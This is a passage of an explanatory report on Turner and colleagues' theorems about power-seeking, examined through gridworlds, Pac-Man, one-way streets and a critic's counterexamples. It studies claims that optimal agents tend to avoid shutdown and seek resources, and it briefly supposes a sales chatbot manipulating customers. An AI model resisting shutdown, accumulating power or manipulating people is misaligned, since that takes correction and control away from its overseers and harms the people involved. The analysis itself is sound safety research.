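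The orbit count leaves out reward functions that ignore the vase, because they make both actions optimal. A robot with such a goal has no reason to spare the vase, and it has a reason to break it if the vase is in the way. But the model assumes that the robot moves forward equally fast whether or not it breaks the vase. If walking around the vase takes one more step, the futures no longer match, as with the corridor, and proposition 6.9 does not apply.

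## Checking for a symmetry when only long-run average reward counts

In the two-room environment, a corridor one state long was enough to break the match between the rooms. Such a delay doesn't matter if only the average reward per step counts, because the agent passes through the corridor once and spends the rest of an endless run elsewhere. Whatever it collects on the way adds nothing to the average, so we only have to compare the places where the agent can end up.

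### Long-run distributions

Turner and colleagues call a long-run distribution a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. To get it, they multiply every count in the visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1. The result is the share of time the policy spends in each state.

The policy that goes left to A and then stays in B forever has counts of 1 for Start, γ for A and γ²/(1 − γ) for B. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the first two shrink to 0 as γ approaches 1, and the third becomes γ², which approaches 1. So in the long run the policy spends all its time in B. If it alternates between B and C instead, it spends half its time in each, whichever comes first.

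From Start, the two-room environment has eleven visit distributions but only six long-run distributions:

| Where the agent ends up | Share of time | Single best for some reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | All in Off | Yes |
| Staying in B | All in B | Yes |
| Alternating between B and C | Half in each | Yes, if only C has a reward |
| Staying in B′ | All in B′ | Yes |
| Staying in C′ | All in C′ | Yes |
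| Alternating between B′ and C′ | Half in each | No |

So five of the six are undominated. Adding the corridor changes nothing in the table.

A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, it achieves the highest average reward attainable from there.

### Comparing the POWER of two states

When γ = 1, the POWER of a state is the highest average reward attainable from it, averaged over the reward prior. Proposition 6.12 applies when the long-run distributions attainable from a state s contain a copy of the undominated ones attainable from a state s′. In that case, in the orbit of every bounded prior, at least as many priors give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give it strictly less. If s also has an undominated long-run distribution outside the copy, the same claim with s and s′ swapped is false.

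We can compare B′ with Off by swapping the two states. An agent in Off can only stay there, and the swap turns this into staying in B′. An agent in B′ can also go to C′ and stay there, which is not in the copy of Off's options. So B′ tends to have more POWER than Off, and the reverse is not true.

This comparison can distinguish between states only if the agent can permanently lose access to something. Turner proves in his thesis that if every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1.

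### Comparing two sets of outcomes

Theorem 6.13 is about optimal behaviour. It compares two sets of long-run distributions, a larger and a smaller one, both attainable from the agent's present state. Its two conditions are those of theorem D.11, with one copy instead of *n*:

- A single involution turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.
- No distribution in either set shares a state with any undominated distribution that is in neither set.

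If both hold, then in the orbit of every prior, the priors that make average-optimal policies strictly more likely to end up in the larger set than in the smaller one are at least as numerous as those that make the smaller set strictly more likely. For single reward functions, this is again an orbit majority. If the larger set has an undominated member outside the copy, the same claim with the two sets swapped is false.

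For the two rooms, the smaller set contains the two distributions in the left room, and the larger set contains the three in the right room. Swapping B with B′ and C with C′ gives a copy of the smaller set inside the larger one. The copy leaves out only the distribution for staying in C′. Off is the only distribution in neither set, and it shares no state with them. So average-optimal policies tend to end up in the right room rather than the left one, with or without the corridor.

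With the corridor in place, there are 36 ways to assign a reward of 0 to two of the nine states and 1 to the rest. By average reward, right is strictly better in 8 of them, left is strictly better in 1, and the two rooms tie in the other 27.

### Why the sets may not share states with the rest

The second condition is easy to overlook because it can fail even when a suitable swap exists. Suppose we compare shutdown with staying in B. Swapping Off and B turns one into the other, so the first condition holds. But the second condition fails, because alternating between B and C is undominated, is in neither set, and uses B.

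Suppose one of the eight original states has a reward of 10, another has 6 and the other six have 0. Of the 56 ways to arrange these rewards, 11 strictly favour Off over staying in B, and 10 strictly favour the reverse. So staying in B does not have an orbit majority, although the swap seemed to guarantee one. This is because, as in the earlier example of candy, chocolate and a hug, the swap can also raise the value of alternating, which then beats staying in B.

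The remedy here is to add the alternation to the larger set. The comparison is then between Off and the whole left room. Nothing outside these two sets shares a state with them, so the theorem applies. In the same orbit, 17 arrangements strictly favour the left room and 11 strictly favour Off. The conclusion is weaker because it is about the left room as a whole, not about staying in B in particular.

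Only undominated distributions can cause this problem. Turner and colleagues suggest that the theorem suits environments with regular layouts, such as three similar rooms through which a robot can move reliably. The robot could also patrol between two of the rooms forever, visiting states in both. If it can stand still at every point of the patrol, the patrol is dominated, because standing still at the best point is at least as good. If the patrol passes through a doorway where the robot can't stop, patrolling may be the best way to collect a reward in the doorway, and then the patrol's distribution has to go into one of the sets.

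### The argument about shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a comparison between a single one-state loop and everything else. As before, this kind of comparison satisfies the second condition automatically. If the agent can reach at least two one-state loops with certainty, then for any one of them, average-optimal policies tend to end up outside that loop. If there is a third such loop, the reverse claim is false.

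The argument about shutdown takes four steps, here with the two rooms as the example.

1. Represent shutdown as a terminal state, here Off.
2. Look for other one-state loops that the agent can reach with certainty. From Start these are B, B′ and C′.
3. Apply the corollary. Average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than Off, and because there are at least three loops in all, the reverse is false.
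4. Use the fact that Off is terminal. An agent that ends up elsewhere can never have entered Off, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

The fourth step would fail for a loop that the agent can leave. For example, if a robot can stand still in the centre of a room, that spot is a one-state loop. By the corollary, average-optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, but they may still cross the spot any number of times.

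The count in step 2 also matters. The three-state robot from the start of this report had only two one-state loops, Working and Off, so the corollary's first claim holds for it but the second doesn't, and its goals split evenly between the two. If the robot could reach one more such loop, more goals would favor avoiding shutdown than favor shutting down.

Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. This follows within the model, provided that shutdown is one terminal state and the agent has a reliable way to avoid it. But the same reasoning applies to any single outcome, because most reward functions in an orbit make some other outcome better. For example, most of them don't make it best to stay in C′, which is in the room with more options. Shutdown differs because entering it rules out all other outcomes,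 whereas an agent in C′ can still go to B′. The argument also depends on the modeler's choice to represent shutdown as one state rather than many.

### Pac-Man with predictable ghosts

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so that any state can have any reward. Suppose the ghosts' moves are fully predictable and one ghost is immediately to Pac-Man's left.

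If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost catches it, and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final positions. This state is terminal, so going left leads to exactly one long-run distribution. If Pac-Man goes another way, it can reach thousands of long-run distributions, many of which are one-state loops. Corollary 6.14 therefore applies, and average-optimal policies tend not to end up in that particular "game over" state, which means they tend not to go left.

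Even if Pac-Man could reach the same "game over" state later by another route, a policy whose best outcome lies elsewhere still can't go left now.

The result is about avoiding immediate death, which is weaker than surviving. Because the ghosts keep moving, the state keeps changing during play, so the one-state loops Pac-Man can reach by not going left are probably mostly other "game over" states, with the characters in different positions. If a reward function gives its highest reward to one of those states, Pac-Man does best by staying alive only until it can die in that state. These reward functions count towards the majority against going left. This version of the argument needs predictable ghosts, since with random ghosts Pac-Man might not be able to guarantee reaching a chosen final position.

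### Where the agent ends up, and which way it goes

Theorem 6.13 compares destinations. To conclude anything about the agent's next action, we also have to know which actions lead to which destinations, and sometimes two actions lead to the same one.

Suppose the agent can go from the start to a lounge or a hall. From the lounge, it can stay forever or go on to the hall. The hall leads to a library and a garden, both terminal. The agent can therefore reach three one-state loops from the lounge and two from the hall. With independent, uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the lounge has a POWER of 3/4 at γ = 1 and the hall 2/3. These are the figures from the environment mentioned earlier, and they show how the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal.

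If the three loops have different rewards, the lounge has the highest reward in a third of the arrangements, and the agent should go there. In the other two thirds, the library or the garden is best. Getting there through the lounge doesn't lower the average reward, so both actions are average-optimal. But at any γ close enough to 1, the direct route is better, because the agent would otherwise spend a step in the lounge instead of in the better place. So the hall is the best first move for two thirds of the arrangements, even though the lounge keeps more options open.

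Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the claim about actions to forks, where two actions lead to sets of long-run distributions with no member in common and one set contains a copy of the other. If the theorem's condition on shared states also holds, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be average-optimal, and by proposition 6.12 it also tends to seek more POWER. The lounge and the hall are not a fork, because both lead to the library and the garden. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, which seems plausible, though they don't survey any environments.

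The same distinction matters for an informal argument about resources in Turner's thesis. He compares the terminal states an agent can reach with $1,000 and two months to those it can reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, and he speculates that optimal policies with γ near 1 therefore tend to seek nearly all available resources. But a rich agent can presumably do most of what a poor one can, so the two sets overlap, like those of the lounge and the hall. The argument therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent can reach only with the larger budget. If these outnumber the rest, most arrangements put the highest reward on one of them, and the agent has to get the money first. They may well outnumber the rest for money in general, but nobody has counted the states, and Turner himself calls the argument speculation.

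### Discount rates just below 1

Average reward is a limiting case, and an agent with a discount rate of 0.99 still gives a little weight to reward in the corridor. But if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some prior, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ all the way up to 1.

The corridor shows how close that might be. Turner's thesis has a formula for states with only one way out, which gives the corridor a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 under the uniform prior. At γ = 0.5 this is 0.58, less than the 0.61 for going left to A. At γ = 0.9 the corridor has 0.65 and A has 0.59. Going right always seeks more POWER when γ is above about 0.62, as it does in the limit.

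For optimality, the 2021 paper left the connection to future work, as did the thesis a year later. The thesis does contain a partial result for continuous priors, under which exact ties have probability zero. If a visit distribution still has a positive probability of being optimal as γ approaches 1, then both it and its long-run distribution are undominated. Turner conjectures a converse for IID priors. He also conjectures that under such priors the ranking of any two visit distributions by their probability of being optimal eventually settles as γ approaches 1.

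Ties are an obstacle to any stronger result: an orbit majority for average reward does not, in general, give an orbit majority at discount rates near 1, even at a fork. In the corridor example with two 0s, right leads 8 to 1 on average reward, yet left leads 12 to 11 at every γ below 1. If the agent discounts at all, the rewards on the way can break the 27 ties. They break 11 in favour of left and only 5 in favour of right, because there is an extra state on the way to the right room.

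Suppose a reward function has no ties, so that a single long-run distribution is best, and only one action leads to it. That distribution may earn only slightly more reward per step than the others, but the advantage lasts forever, so for γ close enough to 1 it outweighs anything the agent can gain or lose on the way. How close γ must be depends on the rewards, and a smaller advantage requires a γ closer to 1. If every reward function in an orbit has a single best long-run distribution, the count at a fork is therefore the same for γ close enough to 1 as for average reward. But a designer who uses only 0s and 1s as rewards will often produce ties.

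## Transitions that break the symmetry: chance, cycles and reversible actions

In almost every environment so far, each action has one certain result, but the theorems don't require this. Turner and colleagues write that their results also apply to stochastic environments, where the next state depends partly on chance, and that they use a deterministic example only for clarity. The critic who raised the vase objection in the 2021 debate replied that the theorems almost never apply to such environments. Both claims can be true, because a copy has to match the original's probabilities exactly, and most stochastic environments contain no such copy.

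### A ghost that moves at random

The argument that Pac-Man tends not to run into a ghost assumed that the ghosts move predictably. The critic proposed a version in which at least one ghost is always moving at random. If Pac-Man survives the next move in this version, it can't guarantee any particular "game over" state, because each one includes the ghosts' positions. Its long-run distribution therefore covers several states under any policy.

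A Pac-Man that has died stays in one final state forever, so that state has a share of 1 in its long-run distribution. Relabelling states cannot turn a share of 1 into several smaller shares. The futures after surviving therefore contain no copy of the future after dying, and neither proposition 6.12 nor corollary 6.14 applies.

The critic added that the original game qualifies only because of a quirk in how its ghosts move. They move at random only in a "frightened" mode, when they can't kill Pac-Man, and Pac-Man can avoid that mode by not eating the pellets that trigger it.

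In a small version of the game, the majority disappears along with the proof. Suppose going left ends the game at once in a known final state. Going right leads to a junction where Pac-Man can turn up or down, and a ghost then moves at random. Turning up leads to one of two other final states with equal probability, and turning down leads to one of another two, also with equal probability. Because only average reward counts, the best choice depends entirely on the rewards of the five final states.

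If one final state has reward 1 and the others have 0, four arrangements favour going right and one favours going left. But if the five rewards are 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0, 32 of the 60 possible arrangements strictly favour going left and 28 strictly favour going right. When the final state on the left has the 10 or the 9, Pac-Man gets the full reward by going left. On the right, a good reward is usually paired with a bad one, and Pac-Man can expect only their average.

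So neither action has an orbit majority. Survival still does better overall under some priors. For example, if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right is best with probability 37/60, or about 0.62. With a predictable ghost and the same five final states, that probability would be 0.8.

### Chance that leaves the symmetry in place

Now suppose going left is also a gamble, ending in one of two final states with equal probability. Going right still offers a choice between two such gambles, "up" and "down", so there are six final states in all. Swapping the two states on the left with the two behind "up" turns one gamble into the other, and the same works for "down", so the right branch contains two separate copies of the left one. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then applies, and in every orbit at least twice as many reward functions strictly favour right as strictly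 favour left.

Chance enters this environment at the same point as before, but a 50/50 gamble now has 50/50 gambles to match it. If the gambles on the right were 51/49, there would again be no copy. The critic gave a more extreme example, an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746. If no transition after the other action has that probability, no relabelling can produce a match.

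The critic also asked Turner for an environment that satisfies the theorems and has randomness in every transition. Adding a coin to the choice between candy now and chocolate or a hug later produces one. The coin is tossed again at every step, and each state records how it landed. Candy becomes two states, "candy with heads" and "candy with tails", and an agent that chooses candy spends half its time in each. Swapping both with the corresponding chocolate states preserves the symmetry. This meets the request, but only because the coin is unrelated to the options the agent is choosing between.

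In a more useful case, chance affects only timing. The robot's faulty off switch works nine times out of ten, so a robot that keeps choosing *stop* will end up in Off with probability 1. The chance that it is still running after ten attempts is one in ten billion. Its long-run distribution is the same as with a perfect switch, so the average-reward results still hold. At a discount rate below 1, however, the delay breaks the step-by-step match, as the corridor did.

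### Matches that are nearly exact

Real environments will often have futures that nearly, but not exactly, match. Turner and colleagues write in their discussion that "irregular stochasticity" can make it hard to satisfy the similarity requirement of theorem 6.13, and they leave "almost similar" sets of long-run distributions to future work.

Turner has also conceded that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the conditions. As the critic pointed out, this is a separate concession. A randomly generated environment has transitions that were drawn at random beforehand and may be fully deterministic after that, while a stochastic environment has chance in the transitions themselves, even if it was carefully designed. Both problems occur when the transition probabilities are themselves drawn from a continuous range, because two such numbers are almost never equal.

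In the online debate, Turner gave a rough argument, without a proof, that small breaks in the symmetry should not matter much. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that an action is optimal should change continuously as the available visit distributions change. The theorems should then almost hold in an environment that almost has the symmetry, and most orbits should still agree.

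In the candy example, suppose an agent that waits and chooses chocolate gets a hug instead with a small probability ε, and an agent that waits and chooses the hug gets chocolate with the same probability. Candy remains certain, so for any ε above 0, the options available after waiting no longer include a copy of it.

The three rewards, from highest to lowest, are *a*, *b* and *c*. Candy is best if its reward is *a*, and waiting is best if candy's reward is *c*. If candy's reward is *b*, waiting is best only if (1 − ε)*a* + ε*c* is more than *b*. With uniform rewards, *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between *c* and *a*, so this happens with probability 1 − ε. Waiting is therefore best with probability (2 − ε)/3.

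| Probability ε of getting the wrong outcome | Probability that waiting is best (uniform rewards) | Arrangements of 10, 10 and 0 that strictly favour waiting | Arrangements that strictly favour candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.663 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The second column supports Turner. A 1% error rate barely changes the probability, and 99% of the orbits drawn from the uniform prior still split four to two in favor of waiting.

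But the orbit majority no longer holds for any ε above 0. In the orbit of 10, 10 and 0, even the slightest uncertainty about the later outcome breaks both ties in candy's favour, so the orbit now favours candy. The same happens with every list whose two highest rewards are equal and whose third is lower.

We can roughly bound the effect of an inexact match. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each future in one branch differs from an exact match by moving a probability of at most ε from some final states to others. This changes the average reward of each future by at most ε, so the best value in that branch also changes by at most ε. Every preference with a margin larger than ε therefore stays the same. A general theorem would have to limit how many reward functions in an orbit have smaller margins, and in some orbits most of them do.

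No such theorem seems to have appeared in the five years after the paper. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, discusses the result for exact symmetries. It also simplifies the model so that each action in a state leads to exactly one next state, so the difficulty with chance does not come up.

### The one-way street

Some deterministic environments are also a problem for the symmetry argument. The critic described a car on a one-way street with five positions. At each of the first four, the car can stay or move on to the next. At the fifth, which we can think of as shutdown, it can only stay.

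A car that stays at the first position can still reach all five, but once it moves on, it can never return to the first. By the paper's measure, staying therefore seeks more POWER. But suppose only average reward counts and the five rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution. The car then does best to go to the position with the highest reward and stay there. That position is equally likely to be any of the five, so moving on is the best action with probability 4/5, even though it seeks less POWER.

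| Position | Positions still within reach | POWER with uniform rewards, γ = 1 | Probability that moving on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | (no choice) |

The two measures disagree because they treat staying differently. A policy picks one action for each position, so a policy that stays at position 1 stays there forever, and that action leads to only one outcome. POWER is calculated from the state that the action leads to, which is position 1 again, and counts everything the car could do from there, including moving on. This credits staying with all four outcomes that a policy of staying never reaches.

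Turner replied that the environment is not a counterexample to the theorems, because average-optimal cars tend to end up somewhere other than the last position, as the corollary about one-state loops implies. This is correct, since four fifths of the arrangements of five different rewards put the highest one before the last position. In this sense most goals favour avoiding shutdown, even though at each of the first three positions most goals favour moving towards it.

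The car drives to the end only if moving on is best at every position. Using the probabilities in the last column, the chance of this is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. The contrast is sharper on a street with a hundred positions, where moving on from the first position would be best with probability 0.99 and driving to the end would be best with probability 0.01.

The critic objected to the paper's headline claim that optimal policies tend to seek power in these environments. He said he could find no simple description of which environments the paper covered, and the one-way street seemed to be an exception that nobody had flagged. Turner agreed that the paper should have stated the general principle more clearly. The version he gave is the one for forks, which requires the two actions to have no outcome in common.

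On the street, "stay at 1" and "end up at 2, 3, 4 or 5" have no outcome in common, so by theorem 6.13 moving on tends to be average-optimal. But a conclusion about POWER requires comparing everything attainable from position 1 with everything attainable from position 2, and those two sets share four outcomes. The lounge and the hall have the same kind of overlap.

Overlap doesn't always favour the action with less POWER. Suppose an agent can go left to Off, or right to a junction that leads to Off, a library or a garden, all of which are terminal states. Average reward never strictly favours going left, because an agent whose highest reward is at Off can get there either way. It strictly favours going right in two thirds of the arrangements of three different rewards. If going left led to a separate terminal state instead, a quarter of the arrangements of four different rewards would strictly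 favour going left.

### Actions the agent can undo

A similar mistake can occur when an action leads into a cycle of two states. Suppose a robot starts on a railway platform. It can walk to the café and back, or board a train that goes to the town and never returns. It can also stay in any of these four places for as long as it likes.

If only average reward counts and the four rewards are all different, the café is the best destination in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and the train or the town in 12. In the other 6, the robot should stay where it is. The café is therefore best less often than an apparent symmetry suggests. From the café the robot can stay or go on to the platform, and from the train it can stay or go on to the town. Swapping café with train and platform with town appears to turn the train's set of futures into the café's, which would make going to the café the better choice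 at least half the time.

The swap fails because a policy that sends the robot from the platform to the café will do so every time. The robot can alternate between the two places, but it can't return to the platform and stay there. The check for proposition 6.9 requires the involution to leave the starting state in place, and that rule alone excludes the swap.

The critic raised a two-state cycle of this sort as an objection to an early summary of the theorem, which made an exception only for actions that leave the agent where it is. The summary's writer first thought the cycle was not a counterexample, but then worked out a counterexample with the same layout as the station and added the requirement that the two actions lead to disjoint parts of the environment.

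Going to the café also keeps more POWER than boarding the train. At γ = 1 with uniform rewards, the café has a POWER of 4/5, since the agent can still reach all four places, and the train has 2/3. The platform also has 4/5, and its equality with the café is an instance of a general limit on how much POWER an agent can gain or lose through a reversible step.

Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues states the limit. Suppose the agent can get from s to s′ in one step with certainty, and back again in the same way. If all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, then

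|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states differ by at most 0.01. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.1, and at γ = 1 they do not differ.

The reason is that an agent in s can always step to s′ and then do whatever is best from there. On POWER's scale, this plan gives the reward of s′ a weight of 1 − γ and the POWER of s′ a weight of γ. So the POWER of s is at least

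(1 − γ) × the average reward of s′ + γ × POWER(s′, γ)

and it can fall short of the POWER of s′ by no more than 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. The same argument works in the other direction.

Differences in POWER can be much smaller than the proposition's limit. In the two-room environment, the agent can go from B to C and back. Under the uniform prior at γ = 0.99, B has a POWER of about 0.5838 and C about 0.5829. The difference is less than a tenth of the limit.

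For a patient agent, then, a step that it can immediately reverse hardly changes its POWER. Ten such steps in a row change it by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99, because the limits on each step add up. The theorems about POWER are about how often one state has strictly more than another, not how much more. A robot may therefore "tend to seek POWER", in the exact sense of the definition, by moving from one spot in a room to the next, even if the move barely changes its POWER. Large differences require something that the agent can't quickly undo, such as boarding the train.

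### The critic's list

The critic later summed up his objections in a list of four kinds of environment where, he said, the theorems generally or sometimes fail to apply:

- environments with chance in their transitions
- environments with cycles, other than a terminal state's loop to itself
- states from which the agent can take a reversible action
- states from which only one action leads to a cycle of a certain length, if that action is not the one that seeks POWER

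The list of warning signs is good, but parts of it are too broad. The matching gambles are an exception to the item about chance. He said only that the theorems *may* not apply when there are cycles, and the two rooms show that this caution was justified. Both contain two-state cycles, but proposition 6.9 still applies because those cycles come after the choice and don't lead back to it.

The item about reversible actions also has exceptions. Suppose an agent's only actions at the start are to go left to a terminal state or right to a room, where it can stay or turn back. Swapping the terminal state with the room turns the only future on the left into one of the futures on the right, so the pairing argument works at every discount rate, even though going right is reversible. For example, if one of the three states has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, going right is strictly better in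 two of the three cases. For the POWER claim, the conditions of proposition 6.9 exclude only a return after the action with *fewer* futures, and for the claim about optimal actions, they exclude only a return that makes a third action available.

Differences in cycle length leave a gap in the proof. Suppose going left leads to a cycle of three states, where the agent has to keep moving, and going right leads to a choice of four terminal states. An agent in the cycle spends a third of its time in each state. No future on the right has that form, so the right branch contains no copy of the left one.

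The theorem doesn't apply to this environment, but right still has an orbit majority for average reward. The average of three rewards is never higher than the highest of them, so going left is strictly better only if the highest reward of all is on the roundabout. With seven different rewards, this happens in three sevenths of the arrangements, and even then the other two states on the roundabout may lower the average too much for left to be better. In the remaining four sevenths, right is strictly better. If several states share the highest reward, left can be strictly better only if all of them are on the roundabout, so ties don't give left a majority either.

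Turner seems to have had such cases in mind in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he conceded that his power-seeking theorem "wasn't as suggestive" as he had thought. But he still held that power-seeking doesn't go away just because some cycles are longer than one state. The roundabout example supports this, though the station platform example shows that some cycles do reverse the expected result.

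Removing cycles from the model doesn't solve the problem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces Markov decision processes with finite decision trees, in which an agent never returns to an earlier choice and its goal concerns only the final outcome. Even then, many situations offer options that no suitable notion of power can rank, and in those situations a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that such results are more likely to be predictive if future systems have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an option would presumably include so much of what the others offer that it would clearly rank above them.

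### A short checklist

Before citing one of the theorems for a particular environment, it helps to go through these questions.

1. **Does chance affect where the agent ends up, or only when?** For average reward, a random delay is harmless. A random destination needs a counterpart with exactly the same probabilities.
2. **Can the agent come back to the choice?** If so, check which action allows the return and whether a third action is available. Staying put also counts as coming back.
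3. **Does any outcome lie behind both actions?** If so, count the outcomes that only one action can reach, and don't infer the best action from POWER.
4. **Does the smaller branch contain a cycle with no counterpart in the larger one?** Cross it out if it is dominated. Otherwise there is no copy.
5. **If there is no copy, is there another argument?** Try a few small orbits by hand, including some with repeated rewards. One orbit that goes the other way refutes the majority, as with the random ghost. If none turns up, there may be a direct argument, as with the roundabout.

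## How the description of states creates or removes the symmetry

All the checks so far started from a given list of states. An orbit contains every way of assigning a set of rewards to the states on that list, so splitting one state into several, or merging several into one, changes which assignments there are to count, even if the agent's real situation is the same.

### A log of past actions

The critic in the 2021 debate, who posts as Ofer, gave the example of a student who writes down every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, two situations that differ only in how the student got there become separate states. Turner quotes the example in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021), his reply to objections of this kind.

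The effect is easy to calculate for a robot that sends three signals in a row, each either *a* or *b*. If the first signal is *a*, the robot shuts down, and the other two signals have no effect. If the first signal is *b*, the robot stays on, and the other two signals determine which of four rooms it enters and remains in forever. So there is one final state after shutdown and four after staying on.

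Adding a log that records all three signals splits Off into four final states, with the logs *aaa*, *aab*, *aba* and *abb*. In a Markov decision process the agent picks an action in every state, even where actions do nothing, so the log keeps growing after shutdown. There are still four rooms, because each had only one route leading to it.

| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Final states after shutdown | 1 | 4 |
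| Final states after staying on | 4 | 4 |
| Share of arrangements that favour staying on, if all final rewards differ | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| POWER just after shutdown (uniform rewards, γ = 1) | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| POWER just after staying on (same prior) | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The log keeps the symmetry that the shutdown argument relies on and adds a second one in the opposite direction, because the futures after shutdown now also contain a copy of the futures after staying on. The two branches match step by step, so proposition 6.9 applies both ways and the goals split evenly at every discount rate.

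Ofer concluded that a log of this kind gives every state the same POWER under an IID prior. In a finite tree, this is exactly true only for states at the same level. The robot has a POWER of 4/5 after its first signal, 2/3 after its second and 1/2 at the end, because it has fewer choices left. Equality within a level is still enough to compare two actions.

The larger environment still allows all of the robot's old goals, which are the reward functions that ignore the log and so give all four versions of Off the same reward. Four fifths of them still favour staying on. The even split comes from new goals, such as being off with a log that reads *aba*. Turner agreed in the debate that most reward functions over the enlarged set of states favour no particular action. He added that an IID prior over the original states becomes a very unusual prior over the new ones, since every reward function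 it can produce ignores the log. Under that prior, the tendency to avoid shutdown is as strong as before.

Ofer replied that adding a log which affects nothing should not refute the instrumental convergence thesis. He also denied that the log was artificial. If a security camera films the robot, the recording is part of the world and has the same effect as the log. More generally, in a deterministic world whose history one can reconstruct from its present state, every state implicitly contains a log.

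Turner replied to the camera example that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording, whereas the log goes on registering actions after the agent has been blown up. If the log stops when the robot shuts down, there is only one version of Off again, and the count returns to four to one. Ofer himself had made an exception for cases in which several actions lead to the same next state, since no one could then tell which action the agent had taken. The theorems usually model shutdown as such a case. To even out the count, something has to record commands that have no other effect. Ofer suggested imagining a robot in a box that can't influence anything outside but whose choices the logger still detects. That works, but the robot then still controls the contents of the log.

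### Does the agent's design fix the description?

Redrawing the diagram can also change the count. In the example that opens *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on Turner's website, an agent can go down to one terminal state or right towards three others. If the four rewards are all different and only average reward matters, three quarters of the ways to arrange them favour going right. But someone might claim that the bottom state is really a million states that look alike to us, in which case nearly all arrangements favour going down.

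Turner once accepted this as a sign that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but he rejects that view in the post. A trained policy takes in an observation in some encoding, such as a screen image, and puts out an action in another, such as a number from 1 to 10. These two encodings form the interface between the agent and the world. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, then the interface and the dynamics of the world together determine the states, actions and transition probabilities, so a modeller can't add extra states at will. Turner gives the example of claiming that Pac-Man's "game over" state is secretly five googolplex states (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Anyone can check the encoding and see that this is false, but he writes that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to die at once.

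A commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. One could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Surviving would then offer no more final states than dying. Turner replied that the interface need not be unique. To predict what will happen, one considers the real environment, then the encodings that designers might give the agent, then the rewards they might use with each encoding, and then what the theorems imply in each case. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little practical difference, but said he was not yet claiming it.

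This answers the complaint that the diagram is arbitrary, at least for a system that already exists and observes everything relevant. The answer is weaker for other systems. A single camera image, for example, doesn't show how fast things are moving or what is behind a door, so the next observation also depends on the past. Designers usually handle this by letting the agent remember earlier observations and actions, which puts a log of them into its state. The log is then part of the system's design rather than something a critic added to the description.

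Ofer's example of a chatbot that acts as a salesperson has this form. Suppose its state is all the text it and the customer have written so far. If that includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, the tree has equal branches everywhere and every state has the same POWER. Turner accepted this and concluded that most goals over such transcripts favour no particular kind of text. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer and take control of resources to increase what the customer pays. Turner replied that this was one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most reward functions.

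The two were talking about different sets of goals. Turner is right about the set of all possible ways of rewarding transcripts, because a closed window doesn't limit what the chatbot can write. But a company that deploys a sales chatbot will reward it for money, and many transcripts bring in the same amount. The encoding determines which situations a reward function could assign different rewards to, but not which ones the designer's reward function will. The orbit count treats every possible distinction as equally available.

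### Rewards that depend on features

In a 2022 post, Turner accepted that designers never choose a separate reward for each of a trillion states. They reward features, which are properties that states can share, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten or whether a football team has scored. In the simplest version, a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The designer chooses the weights, so the relevant orbit consists of all the ways to assign those weights to the features. A permutation of the states matters only if it corresponds to a permutation of the weights.

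Turner's first example is a small gridworld, a grid of squares that the agent moves between. If the agent goes left, it can reach two squares where it can stay: one blank and one with a triangle. If it goes right, it can reach three: one blank, one with a circle and one with a star. If each square has its own reward, this is the earlier case of two outcomes against three, where the guaranteed odds are only one to one.

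Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. The blank squares all have reward 0, and the designer chooses a weight for each of the triangle, the circle and the star. The set on the right now contains two copies of the set on the left, one with the circle in place of the triangle and one with the star. In every orbit of weights, at least twice as many arrangements strictly favour right as strictly favour left. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, for example, the count is four to two. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best on a blank square, and both sides have one, so every arrangement is a tie.

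Features strengthen the majority here, but they can also weaken it. Turner mentions a description with only two features, dead and alive, which gives even odds, although counting separate states might give a thousand to one.

He also gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. It carries over if, for every state, swapping the labels on the state's features gives the features of its partner. In the gridworld, the triangle's square is swapped with the circle's square. Swapping the two shape labels turns "triangle" into "circle", which is the shape on the partner square.

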